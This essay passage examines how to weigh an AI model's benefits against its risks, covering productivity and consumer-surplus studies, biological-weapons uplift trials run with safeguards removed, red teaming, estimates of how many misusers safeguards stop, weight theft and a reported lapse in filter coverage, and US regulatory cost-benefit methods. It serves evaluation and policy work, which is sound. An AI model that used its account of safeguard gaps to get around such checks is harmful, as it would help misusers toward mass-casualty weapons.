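Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that this made each researcher at least twice as productive overall, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

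A gain that gets past the bottlenecks may still be someone else's loss. If a new app takes a million users from an old one, society gains only as much as those people prefer the new app. Economists call this *displacement*. It could explain the flat usage totals in the app marketplaces, but so could slow discovery of good apps.

Displacement is complete when people compete for a fixed number of rewards. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and AI improves their applications. A trial that gave AI to half of them would find that it helped people get hired, but every extra job in that half would come from the other half. If all 100 use AI, ten people still get jobs. Society gains the time applicants save on writing. It also gains if employers choose better as a result, and loses if they choose worse. To measure these overall effects, researchers would have to give AI to everyone in some job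 markets and to no one in others, which a developer can hardly do before release.

Using AI can also take up the time of people outside the trial. Scientific American describes engineers who help co-workers finish incomplete AI-written software, and core developers of open-source projects who lose time to low-quality AI submissions. If researchers time only the person using AI, they will record the time saved without subtracting the time other people lose.

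### Better homework and worse learning

In education, even the user may not benefit from finishing a task faster, because the point of homework is to learn. A Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues from November 2026 found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education, about 3%. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 described randomised trials or similar designs, but the review included only 32 of those. The screening relied partly on a language model and the collection consists mostly of preprints, so the reviewers may have missed some good studies.

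A review of 52 papers suggests that students learn more when AI explains material than when it does the work for them, though neither use helps consistently. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Students often enjoyed learning more with AI but did not learn more. Some studies found gains that lasted between three days and a week, but the reviewers found no evidence on whether AI produces long-term gains. A developer that counted completed assignments or satisfied students as evidence of learning would be claiming a benefit that these studies often did not find.

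### What users would want to be paid

Researchers can estimate *consumer surplus*, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, by asking users how much they would want to be paid to give the product up. This lets users, rather than researchers, decide which tasks matter. Revenue is a poor guide to consumer surplus because so many people use AI for free.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed a sample of US adults who use AI. Each person answered one question, which was whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a certain sum. The sum was one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. From the share who refused each amount, the researchers drew a demand curve, and the area under it gives the average value per user. In March 2026 that was $124.50 a month. With 115 million users, the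 total is

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 = about $172 billion a year

The median was only about $11, so half of the users would have given up every AI tool for a month for that amount or less. About 12% refused even $500, and they account for $60 of the $124.50 average even if each is counted at exactly $500. The true value for these people could be much higher, but it could also be lower, since nobody had to turn down real money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both problems. They also leave out effects on other people, such as addiction and loss of expertise.

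Another weakness of the survey as evidence for a particular release is that respondents imagined losing AI while everyone else kept it. A salesperson might demand $500 to give up AI for fear of falling behind colleagues, yet lose much less if they gave it up too. Adding up such answers counts a competitive advantage as a benefit to society.

The other weakness is that the question covered all AI tools at once, whereas someone without one new model could use another. Respondents used 2.6 products on average, and those who used several did not value AI significantly more than those who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this may mean the tools are close substitutes for the average user. In that case, most of the $172 billion would remain if any single model disappeared.

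Newer figures support some caution about new models. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, an online update of the same research, puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. But the average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from more people using AI.

### Cases and counts in Anthropic's Public Benefit Report

Developers also describe what people have done with their models. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is meant to show the company's progress toward its charter commitment to develop AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, promises "concrete proof" and describes several uses of Claude. Anthropic would need a baseline for each use to estimate its net benefit.

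| What the foreword reports | What to compare it with | The benefit to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The World Health Organization's Africa office writes its Ebola situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day | The time it would take with a rival's model | Staff time saved, and infections prevented if officials act sooner |
| Dashboards built from clinic registers in Burkina Faso flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases | When health workers would have noticed the spike anyway | Patients who got treatment sooner |
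| Security teams found more than 33,000 serious software flaws | Flaws they would have found with other tools | Attacks prevented because someone fixed the flaw in time |
| Claude designed new protein binders, an early step in making some drugs | The weeks or months a specialist usually needs for each target | Working drugs that reach patients earlier |

The Ebola and protein examples do include a baseline, which is how long the work took before. They show that Claude saved time, and in an epidemic a day can matter a lot. They don't show how much would be lost if Anthropic released its next model three months later, since the office would still have the current one. The figure of 33,000 flaws is impressive, but it measures work done, much as a count of commits does in programming, and finding a flaw prevents harm only if someone fixes it.

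Amodei also draws on 81,000 interviews, quoting users on what AI has done for them. A worker in Colombia, for example, said it gave her time to cook with her mother. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, the company invited Claude users to take part during one week in December. People who had given up on Claude or never used it were probably less likely to answer. Anthropic also published unfavourable answers, including one from a support specialist whose employer had laid them off to replace them with AI.

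Like case reports in medicine, these examples show where to look for benefits but not how large the benefits are. The dashboards in Burkina Faso would be a good subject for a randomised trial. The aid organisation could introduce them in randomly chosen clinics first and compare how quickly patients get treatment with and without them.

### Lost hiring by the same standard

Critics of AI need a baseline as well, especially for diffuse harms. If AI lowers the chance of finding a first job by one percentage point for each of a million graduates, about 10,000 more of them will fail to find one. No graduate without a job can tell whether AI was the reason.

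*Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a study by three Stanford economists, which found that the number of US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, fell by 16% between 2022 and 2025. Employment of experienced workers in those jobs remained stable. The economists attribute the decline to AI. But the paper also cites a 2026 study led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring for such entry-level jobs had begun to weaken earlier. If so, part of the 16% decline would have happened without AI, just as part of the doubling in pull requests would have.

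Wilmers and colleagues found that junior staff have made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hires as its use of agents has grown. This fits the economists' explanation, but it comes from one company, and a growing company can hire more junior staff even as their share falls.

Displacement applies to harms too. A graduate who doesn't get a software job may find another one, so the loss is the difference in pay and experience, not the whole salary. The employer's savings are a benefit, but an analyst who counts them must also count the graduate's loss, or the result will overstate the net benefit. Analysts can't yet attribute figures for either benefits or harms to a particular model, and they can't measure lost hiring at all before release.

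### How wide an honest range would be

Forecasts for the whole economy don't help much in estimating a single model's benefits. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by less than 0.66% over ten years. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* range from business as usual in 2030 to growth faster than any in history, with lower wages and worse job prospects for knowledge workers. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of AI in US productivity statistics by March 2026. All three sources cover AI in general, but a developer needs to estimate the contribution of one model.

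The consumer surveys allow a rough estimate of the benefit of a hypothetical model that a fifth of US users adopt and that its developer replaces after six months. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the average monthly value of AI rose by $26.50 per user, or about $37 billion a year across 115 million users. If the new model brings its own users a gain of the same size, its benefit over six months is about $3.7 billion. Using the rise in the median instead, about $8 a month, gives $1.1 billion. If the value per user changes as it did between March and July 2026, when it slipped, the benefit is about zero.

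The estimated benefit to this model's American users would therefore range from nothing to nearly $4 billion. If the alternative is releasing it three months later, the top of the range is about $1.8 billion. Both figures probably include some value that came from people getting better at using AI rather than from the model itself, but they leave out users abroad and most of the gains to employers and science. Lost hiring could push the bottom of the range below zero. A discovery such as a new medicine could be worth more than everything else in the range, but a developer who includes that possibility needs evidence of how likely it is.

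Results for the previous model can narrow this range only if they still apply to the new one, and the programming studies give mixed evidence on whether they do. Among developers who took part in both METR trials, AI seemed to go from slowing work down to speeding it up within about a year. In another study, He and colleagues could not separate the effects of three successive Claude models. When they tested a made-up release date in a month without a launch, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

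Measures of finished work seem to carry over better from one model to the next. The gain in commits grew from about 40% with autocomplete to 180% with the newest agents, while the gain in releases grew only from 10% to 30%. If human reviewers are the bottleneck, a model that writes code faster won't change the number of releases much, and a developer can reasonably use the old result as a starting point. That starting point no longer works when a new model also takes over the reviewing. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, so human review may already be less of a bottleneck there.

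## Measuring added danger with uplift studies

A developer that has estimated a model's benefits still has to estimate how much more harm people could do with it. Since the worst attacks are too rare to count during testing, the developer can run an *uplift study*, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI system. The study is designed much like a productivity trial, except that the participants stand in for people who want to do harm. Most published uplift studies concern biological weapons, because a single attack could kill so many people.

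### Standing in for a misuser

Researchers first decide which kind of misuser they are concerned about. A novice may need help with every step, while a trained biologist may need help with only one difficult step, so a model could help one of them a lot and the other hardly at all. The researchers then recruit people with skills similar to the chosen misuser's and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets the model, usually without its safeguards, so that refusals don't make it look less capable than it is. The control group gets ordinary tools, such as search engines and online textbooks.

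Researchers can't ask volunteers to do the dangerous thing itself, so both groups do a stand-in task. It is either written, such as a plan, or practical but harmless. Graders should not know which group produced which work, because a grader who expects the model to help might mark its users more generously. The main result is often a ratio:

uplift ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate with ordinary tools

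A ratio of 2 means that people succeeded twice as often with the model. A ratio of 1 means that it made no difference.

The control group's tools set the baseline, and most studies don't let that group use AI. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April 2026, explicitly measures uplift relative to what people could do with the tools of 2023. The measured uplift includes help that a misuser could already get from a rival's model, so the ratio is closer to absolute risk than to marginal risk. A net-benefit calculation that uses this ratio should also measure benefits against the tools of 2023.

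### Trials on paper

Two early studies of written plans appeared in 2024. RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between the plans of people with a model and those of people with only the internet. However, its participants used public versions of the models, and refusals hindered them. OpenAI tested a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards in a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

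In 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a written trial, which the Future of Life Institute describes in *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it assessed, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 study the year before. After evaluating Opus 4, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic science training develop such weapons.

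The clearest result from written tasks came a year later. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet also had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

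### A trial in the laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether gains like these carry over to practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial, which had 153 participants, compared with ten or fewer in earlier laboratory studies. Most of the 153 were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. In the summer of 2025 they worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions, with no instruction beyond safety training and some practice in using AI.

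Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began. Two coordinators who knew who was in each group collected the samples and shuffled them so that the scorers could not tell whose they were.

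| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main measure) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Estimate for a typical task, pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

On the main measure, the group with models did slightly worse. The pooled estimate instead gives an 85.5% probability that models help at least a little, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and their group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

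### Why the written and laboratory results differ

Models do well on written tests, which measure knowledge. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR 2026). Laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Hands-on skill is therefore a bottleneck, much as code review is for programmers.

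A novice also can't easily tell when a model is wrong. On one task, the models often gave incorrect answers. Participants who used them requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have caught the mistakes, so a small effect on novices doesn't imply a small effect on experts.

People also get less out of a model than they could. In Zhang's study, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. In the laboratory study, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, and those who used the models more did no better on the task where the researchers checked this. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models grew less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

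Part of the gap may come from a limit on how high the ratio can go. Nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time, so a ratio of 4.16 is possible only if the control group succeeds less than 24% of the time. On one laboratory task, 55% of the internet group succeeded, so the ratio could be at most 1.8. It was 1.25. With eight weeks and unlimited attempts, people without AI also had time to find much of the same information slowly. Finding it quickly matters more on a written test with a deadline.

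The laboratory and written figures measure different abilities, and someone misusing a model would need both, so the laboratory figure does not show that the written one is wrong. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best ones.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean no uplift

Nine people in total completed Active Site's core tasks. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to about 1.18, and the main result would have been a small gain. The interval from 0.24 to 2.62 means the data are compatible with models cutting the chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

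The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the low rates actually observed, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

A developer that wants to show a model adds little danger needs a non-inferiority test like the one in the Swedish breast-screening trial, with the top of the interval below a limit set in advance. This takes a lot of people. With n people in each group and a success rate of p, the uncertainty in the ratio is roughly

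standard error of ln(ratio) ≈ √(2 × (1 − p) ÷ (n × p))

and the top of the 95% interval is the estimated ratio multiplied by e^(1.96 × standard error). Suppose that p is 6.6%, that the model makes no difference, and that the estimate comes out at exactly 1. Ruling out a ratio above 2 would still take about 230 people in each group. Ruling out a ratio above 1.2 would take about 3,300. Developers' own trials usually have between 3 and 12.

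Half-hearted participants make the problem worse. Active Site paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and barred them from studying at home. Twenty-five of the 153 left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as failures. Use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) per person. If only some people make real use of the model, the measured ratio shrinks towards 1:

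measured ratio = 1 + share who really use the model × (true ratio − 1)

If the true uplift ratio is 3 but half the group barely uses the model, the study would measure a ratio of 2. A determined misuser would presumably try harder than a paid volunteer.

Someone trying to misuse a model would also face obstacles that the trial removed. Active Site's participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain anything secretly or join the tasks into one continuous project. The trial did not test whether a model would help with these obstacles. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the trial's authors, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

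### From a ratio to a risk

A net-benefit sum needs a probability of catastrophe, and an uplift study doesn't supply one. Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophe from this kind of misuse is p₀ without the model. If the model multiplies misusers' chance of success by the uplift ratio u, the chance becomes u × p₀, and the difference is the model's contribution:

added risk = (u − 1) × p₀

The table applies the formula to the measured ratios with two invented base probabilities. The results are in extra catastrophes per million years.

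| Uplift ratio | Source of the ratio | If p₀ is 1 in a million | If p₀ is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | Laboratory, bottom of the pooled interval | −0.26 | −26 |
| 1.42 | Laboratory, pooled estimate | 0.42 | 42 |
| 2.62 | Laboratory, top of the pooled interval | 1.62 | 162 |
| 4.16 | Zhang's written tests | 3.16 | 316 |

The added risk is about 7.5 times as large with the written estimate as with the laboratory one, and 100 times as large in one column as in the other. The study measures only the ratio, so even a perfect trial with 10,000 participants would not reduce a hundredfold disagreement among experts about the base probability.

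The formula also assumes that real-world success rises in proportion to success on the task, which forecasters doubt. Those surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the Active Site trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The formula would give an added risk of 4 × p₀, but the forecasters' answer implies 1 × p₀, a quarter as much. This discount is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it seems sensible because an outbreak could also come from skilled people, whom a study of novices doesn't cover.

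The simple formula can also underestimate the added risk. In a trial, the researchers tell everyone to attempt the task, so the model can't change the number of attempts. Outside the trial, a model that makes a project look feasible might lead people to try it who otherwise never would have. If twice as many people tried, each with a ratio of 1.42, the overall risk would be 2.84 times the base and the added risk would be 1.84 × p₀, more than four times the figure in the simple formula.

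### What the studies do in a safety case

Developers mostly use uplift studies to decide which argument they need to make. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also helped fund the Active Site trial, describes a two-stage process. A developer first assesses whether a model could give serious help with weapons, for example. If it could, the developer adds protections and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

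At the first stage, a study can support the claim that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic relied partly on this argument for Mythos Preview. It gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons background 16 hours to write a technical protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures per protocol would be notable.

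| Group | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| With Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |

People with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six with only internet access, but nobody produced a complete protocol. Even the best attempt had two critical failures. People with Opus 4.6 did worse than earlier participants with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because the earlier participants had an extra day. A gap of one failure between groups of ten is therefore hard to interpret. In a separate exercise, ten people with the model drafted a more open-ended plan, and graders judged none of the plans both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. The exercise had no control group, so it could show whether the plans were good but not how much the model had improved them.

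This argument gets weaker as models improve. In June 2026, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had Claude Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet and found significant uplift. Five teams of three also drew up plans with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic found it hard to be sure whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, so it assumed that it could. It had taken the same precaution with earlier models, including Opus 4 in 2025. When a developer makes this assumption, its case for release has to rest on safeguards.

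Safeguards need a separate argument because uplift studies usually remove them. If they stop a share s of misusers from getting any help, the formula becomes

added risk = (1 − s) × (u − 1) × p₀

Safeguards that stop 90% of misusers cut the added risk to a tenth. A developer has to attack its own defences to estimate s. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists filters that check conversations as they happen, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, vetting of customers exempt from the filters, and protection against theft of the model. With these in place, the company rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible.

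The value of s depends on who is attacking. The Mythos 5 system card says that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Safeguards can also be off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a long gap in filter coverage that the company disclosed in August. Even a large uplift study would not have revealed this gap.

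A developer has less reason to keep measuring uplift once its safety case relies on safeguards. Anthropic ran no new human trial for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. It compared the model's automated test scores with those of Mythos Preview and carried over the earlier conclusion. Anthropic says in its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it may skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, since the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This is reasonable in a safety case, which only has to establish whether a model is over a threshold. A net-benefit calculation also needs the size of u, because a model far over the threshold adds much more to expected harm than one just over it.

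Developers can also change the threshold. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not meet the new threshold but could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of success. A model can therefore have a ratio well above 1 and still be below the threshold.

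It is also hard to test for substitution by counting successes. According to MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the decision on Mythos 5.1, most of the case depends on red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model and report how useful it was. Their ratings are informative but may be wrong, since programmers who had just used AI misjudged whether it had made them faster. The experts also disagreed in September, when two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's and a third rated it zero.

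### Using the same design to measure benefits

A study of misuse measures only one side of a net-benefit sum. Nothing in the design requires this, since researchers could keep the groups and the blind scoring and replace the stand-in for an attack with a vaccine problem or a software repair. In a sense Active Site did so by accident. Honest students need many of the same laboratory skills, so a ratio of 1.42 would mean 42% more successes for them too. The formula for the benefit has the same form:

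added benefit = (u − 1) × value of what people would achieve without the model

Even when the uplift ratio is identical for malicious users and researchers, it isn't enough to tell whether a model does net good. The ratio multiplies both a small chance of catastrophe and the work of a great many researchers, and the net effect depends on the size of each.

Anthropic has also used an uplift study to measure a benefit. For Mythos 5, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert AI user on a defensive problem in plant science. Three of the biologists were specialists in the field, and three were general microbiologists. After 16 hours, two of the three generalist teams scored higher than every specialist team. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. If they meant eight-hour days for one person, the average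 is 580 hours, about 18 times the 32 person-hours each team spent with the model.

That would be a huge benefit, but no team worked without the model, so the factor of 18 depends on what graders imagined. The teams also produced only a written plan, and Active Site's trial suggests that gains on paper may not fully carry over to practice. Six teams are too few to show that specialists have lost their advantage, just as 153 novices were too few to show that models give no uplift. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five biologists, the specialist teams did slightly better, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

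Anthropic counted the June exercise as evidence of danger. It was the strongest sign from any single evaluation that Mythos 5 might substitute for the experts needed to make novel weapons. If a model lets a generalist match a specialist at protecting crops, it might do the same for someone designing a disease. The company did not use the time saved to estimate a benefit that could be weighed against that danger.

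A trial that did so would need a control group, preferably one using the best model already on sale, and would have to test the product customers get. Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that redirect requests for frontier biology research to an older model. Only vetted users can get the full biological abilities. A fair total would count those users' gains in full, and everyone else's gains in frontier biology only to the extent the filters allow.

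Such trials are too slow to fit a launch schedule. Active Site's results came out six months after its last session, and two new models appeared during the trial. GovAI proposes a separate series of trials, ideally one every six months, and thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. If each round included a useful task alongside the stand-in for a harmful one, with the same participants and models, developers could measure both ratios against a single baseline.

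## Adding up benefits and costs by regulatory impact analysis

A developer that has estimated a model's benefits and its added danger still needs a way to subtract one from the other. US agencies have made this kind of calculation since the early 1980s in *regulatory impact analyses*, which are formal government estimates of the costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires one for any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. Unless a statute requires otherwise, the agency should choose the alternative with the largest net benefit, so it may have to reject a rule that does more good than harm in favor of a better one.

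The instructions for adding up benefits and costs are in Circular A-4, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies.

### Which version is in force

OMB's Circular A-4 has two versions, and the choice between them can change the results of an analysis. OMB issued the first in 2003 and a long revision in November 2023. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the revision applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from January 2025. That same month, President Trump ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 text (White House, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, dates the switch to February.

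The 2003 text is still in force in late 2026. OMB's web list, *Circulars*, is out of date. It shows the 2023 text, and it also shows the 2023 version of a companion circular on federal spending, which OMB's director revoked in April 2025 (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

| Question | 2003 text (in force) | 2023 text (revoked) |
|---|---|---|
| How much less do future effects count? | 3% and 7% less for each year of delay | 2% less, falling to 1.1% for effects about 140 years away |
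| Whose gains and losses count? | Those of US citizens and residents, with effects abroad reported separately | More room to count effects worldwide |
| Does a dollar count the same for rich and poor? | Yes, with a separate description of who gains and loses | Agencies could give more weight to dollars that go to poorer people |

All three differences matter for AI, because a model's users and victims may live in different countries, have different incomes and feel the effects decades apart.

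### Lead in gasoline

OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer on the circular, begins with the need for the rule and with the baseline. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1985 rule removing most of the lead from leaded gasoline predates the circular but shows the steps well.

An agency first explains why people won't solve the problem by themselves. In EPA's analysis of leaded gasoline, the reason was that drivers who bought it paid nothing for the harm their exhaust did to other people's children. EPA compared several stricter schedules with a baseline, the existing limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, and chose a limit of 0.1 grams from 1986. It then expressed the effects in dollars, and its final analysis gave these figures for 1986.

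| Effect | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Less illness and death from high blood pressure in adults | 5,897 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Less medical care and special schooling for children | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra refining cost | −608 |
| Net benefit | 7,212 |

The maintenance savings were spread across about 170 million registered American vehicles, so they came to roughly $5 per vehicle. Hardly anyone would write to Congress about $5, but a refinery owner facing a large bill would have good reason to. Yet the maintenance savings alone exceeded the whole cost of refining. Regulatory impact analysis counts such savings in full however small each person's share, which helps correct for the political tendency to neglect widely spread benefits. Dudley, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, cites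 a long line of research in which price controls and similar regulation favoured organised interests over more diffuse ones.

EPA also recalculated the total without the research on blood pressure, because that research was new. The net benefit fell to about $1.3 billion but stayed positive, so the decision did not depend on the weakest evidence.

An AI developer could use the same arithmetic, but with worse data than EPA's records of repairs and measurements of lead in blood. When a small benefit is spread over many people, errors in the same direction add up. If a survey overstates each person's gain by $10, the total for 100 million users is $1 billion too high, and asking more people the same flawed question doesn't reduce the error.

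Readers can also overlook effects that have no dollar value. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) covers proposed changes to rules for oil and gas sites. Its summary gives the projected economic gain, in millions of dollars, in one table and the projected increase in emissions in another, so a reader who looks only at the dollar total misses the emissions.

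### Discounting the future

Gains and losses often arrive in different years. Analysts convert them to present values by *discounting*, with r for the yearly discount rate and t for the number of years:

present value = future value ÷ (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 7%, a $1 billion loss 30 years from now counts as $131 million today. It counts as $412 million at 3% and $552 million at 2%. A model that helps people now but raises the chance of a disaster later therefore looks better under the 2003 text than under the 2023 one. The difference matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since copies may still be around in 30 years.

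Economists disagree about the right discount rate. The 2023 draft of Circular A-4 proposed 1.7%, partly because the government had been able to borrow at low interest rates. Cordes (2026) replies in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that central banks had deliberately held those rates down. He prefers about 3%, with alternatives from 2% to 5%.

MIT CEEPR (2023), a centre for research on energy and environmental policy, argued that the draft neglected the cost of *aggregate risk*, meaning risk that hits everyone at once. If 1,000 houses burn down in different towns, insurers and neighbours can help the owners, but if one fire destroys a town of 1,000 houses, the neighbours have lost their homes too. Simply adding up the losses gives the same figure in both cases, so the method may understate the harm from a disaster that an AI system helps cause.

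### Putting a value on a life

The *value of a statistical life* is the money officials put on preventing one expected death. They derive it from what people pay for small cuts in risk, often by comparing wages in safer and more dangerous jobs. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die:

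$130 ÷ (1/100,000) = $13 million

The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $13.2 million for 2023. This figure is based on many small choices, such as paying more for a safer car, and isn't what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. It works best for decisions that change each person's risk by about as much as those choices do.

### Winners, losers and compensation

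The final step, subtracting costs from benefits, rests on a test named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A decision passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, even if they never pay that compensation.

Suppose that a model saves employers $3 billion and costs workers $2 billion in wages. Its net benefit is $1 billion, so it passes even if nobody compensates the workers. If the employers' savings come entirely from lower wages, the gain and the loss cancel out, and the total shows no effect.

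Leiserson (2026), in *Reforming regulation*, describes an extreme real case. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against tax avoidance by certain large partnerships, which it expected to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one part, its analysis found only one material effect, which was that businesses would save $163 million in paperwork. It didn't count the lost tax revenue, because taxpayers gain whatever the government loses. Leiserson wants to exempt tax and benefit rules from regulatory impact analysis for this reason, though he thinks the method makes sense for many environmental rules.

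The 2023 text offered a partial remedy. An agency could multiply each person's gains and losses by a weight that depended on income:

weight = (person's income ÷ median income)^(−1.4)

With this formula, a dollar counts as about $2.60 for someone with half the median income and as 38 cents for someone with twice the median. Cordes objects that a weighted total mixes two questions, whether a rule makes society richer and whether it is fair. He would show the unweighted sum first and then describe who gains and who loses. That seems the better approach for an AI release, because the weights can reverse the result and readers should be able to see when they do.

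### Break-even analysis

Some rules are meant to prevent events that nobody can forecast. For these, the 2003 text describes threshold or break-even analysis. The analyst works out how large the unknown number would have to be for benefits to equal costs, and officials then judge whether the real number is likely to be higher or lower.

The US Department of Homeland Security relied on it for rules against terrorism. One of them required travellers arriving by land from Canada and Mexico to show a passport or similar document. Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette, of RAND, worked through that rule in 2008 using an insurance-industry model of terrorist attacks. They calculated

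required cut in risk = yearly cost of the rule ÷ expected yearly loss from terrorism

The model's estimates of the expected loss ranged from $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how the researchers valued deaths and injuries. The rule would cost about $350 million a year, so it had to reduce the risk by 7% to 13% for its benefits to cover its cost. If the true risk of terrorism was half as large, the rule had to reduce it by 14% to 26%. Officials still had to decide whether checking passports could reduce the risk that much.

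Break-even analysis can also count against a policy. John Mueller and Mark Stewart applied it in 2011 to the whole rise in US homeland-security spending since the attacks of September 2001. They found that the extra spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010, or more than four a day, to be worth the money. Few people would believe it stops that many, so analysts can judge the spending without forecasting how many attacks it will prevent.

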